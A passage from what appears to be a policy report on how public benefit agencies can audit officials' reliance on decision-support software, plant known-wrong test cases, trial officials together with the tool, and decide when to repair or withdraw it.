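An agency can't tell what share of the tool's errors officials catch by auditing only the cases where they accepted its recommendation. Suppose officials accepted 100 wrong recommendations in a month. If they also overrode 100 wrong ones, they caught half of the errors, but if they overrode only ten, they caught 9 per cent. The sample of accepted cases would look the same either way, so the agency has to audit a sample of overrides too.

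Food stamp agencies already run a demanding audit of this kind, though they use it to measure payment errors, not reliance on software. Each month, states draw a random sample of recipient households, and auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance Reporting System*, states generally can't use local office staff for these reviews, so that reviewers have no prior knowledge of the case. In a similar audit of a tool that summarises files, the auditor would read the file before the summary.

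The food stamp audits also show how an audit can direct attention to the errors it counts. In the 2024 financial year, they did not count payment errors of $56 or less. U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?* advises states to focus on larger errors than, for example, a missed cost-of-living adjustment that would change a household's benefit by only $10 to $20. That is sensible advice for reducing the official error rate, but the household is still short of the money. A sample of people who receive a benefit also can't reveal anyone the agency wrongly refused, so refusals need a separate sample.

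### Reasons and planted errors

An agency that makes officials explain only their disagreements with a tool could also ask them to explain a random one in ten acceptances, citing something specific that auditors can check, such as the page that supports the decision. At one minute per explanation, this would take about six minutes a day for an official who accepts 59 recommendations. Explaining every acceptance would take her almost an hour, and she would soon start pasting in the same phrase.

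Asking people to give reasons for their decisions may not make them check more. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, expecting to have to give reasons made no significant difference. But participants could follow or reject the dashboard's ratings with equal ease, so the experiment did not test the effect of removing a burden that makes one choice harder than the other.

The agency can plant test cases by occasionally giving officials an old file with a recommendation it knows to be wrong. It tells them afterwards whether they caught the error. Since the agency knows how many errors it planted, it can calculate the share that officials catch, which an audit of accepted cases can't measure. The best evidence that the feedback would help comes from the engineering students who practised on missed alarms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's first experiences with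 a system strongly shape how they use it later, which is a reason to start planting errors in the first weeks.

One person's results mean little here too, because an official who catches three of five planted errors might have a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. If 20 officials together catch 60 of 100, the agency can put the office's rate at roughly 50 to 70 per cent. The agency should also plant correct recommendations that look odd, or staff will learn to pass by rejecting anything unusual. The software has to stop the planted files before a decision reaches a real person, and staff should know that such tests exist.

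### Testing the official and the tool together

A supplier's accuracy figure describes the software alone, but the decisions that reach the public depend on how officials use it. The only way to learn this before launch is to test the software with officials. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), in a study of hiring decisions cited in the OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, found that participants were as likely to follow an unfair AI system as a fair one. Testing the software alone would have shown which system was unfair, but not that people would fail to correct it.

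Such trials are practical. Researchers have run them with Colorado's unemployment officials and with child protection workers, and Green would make evidence of this sort a condition for using a tool at all. The most informative design includes a group that works without the tool, some recommendations that are known to be wrong, and the workload that staff will really have. An invented set of results shows why the workload matters:

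| Arrangement | Errors per 1,000 cases | Staff minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 80 | 25 |
| Officials with the tool, little time | 95 | 7 |
| Officials with the tool, time for full checks | 50 | 20 |

The tool can save 18 minutes per case or prevent 30 errors per 1,000 cases, but not both. If an agency tests the bottom arrangement and then introduces the middle one, it will make more errors than it did before.

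Results also change after launch. Los Angeles caseworkers who tried Nava's benefits chatbot at work for 14 weeks tended to use it less over time, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. The agency should repeat a small version of the test when the software, the rules or the caseload changes.

In a lighter form of testing, a team looks for problems with how people will use a tool. The UK Cabinet Office recommends this in a toolkit described by the OECD, along with having diverse groups challenge the tool's output. The Cabinet Office tried the toolkit on Assist, a language model that more than 200 government teams use, and concluded that risks such as staff blindly following advice were common but preventable. Finding risks in a workshop is useful, but it doesn't show that officials then caught more errors.

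### When to repair or withdraw the tool

All these arrangements assume that a careful official could find and correct the error. Officials could rarely do this for the Michigan fraud findings that came from averaging wages, so the agency had to change its rule.

An agency should repair the tool first when an audit repeatedly finds the same cause of failure, especially if staff can't see the cause or have no power to change it. Until the repair is done, the agency can stop using the tool for the affected cases only. It also has to search past decisions for the same fault, because the repair helps only future claimants.

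Withdrawing the tool is better than improving oversight in a few situations. One is when the tool has no legal basis, as with Robodebt, because more careful officials would only apply an unlawful method more accurately. Another is when the agency cannot say what a correct output would be, as with the Polish profiles, because auditors and clerks then have no standard to check against. A third is when a trial shows that officials do worse with the tool than without it, and that the checking needed to change this would take more time than the tool saves.

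Whether to withdraw a tool depends on what would replace it. Los Angeles caseworkers without a chatbot got about half of the benefit questions wrong, so taking away even a mediocre chatbot could leave their clients worse off. If officials make 80 errors in 1,000 cases on their own and 95 with the tool, and each case takes 18 minutes longer without it, withdrawing the tool prevents 15 errors but adds 300 hours of work. An agency without those hours will build up a backlog, which also harms people by delaying their first payments.
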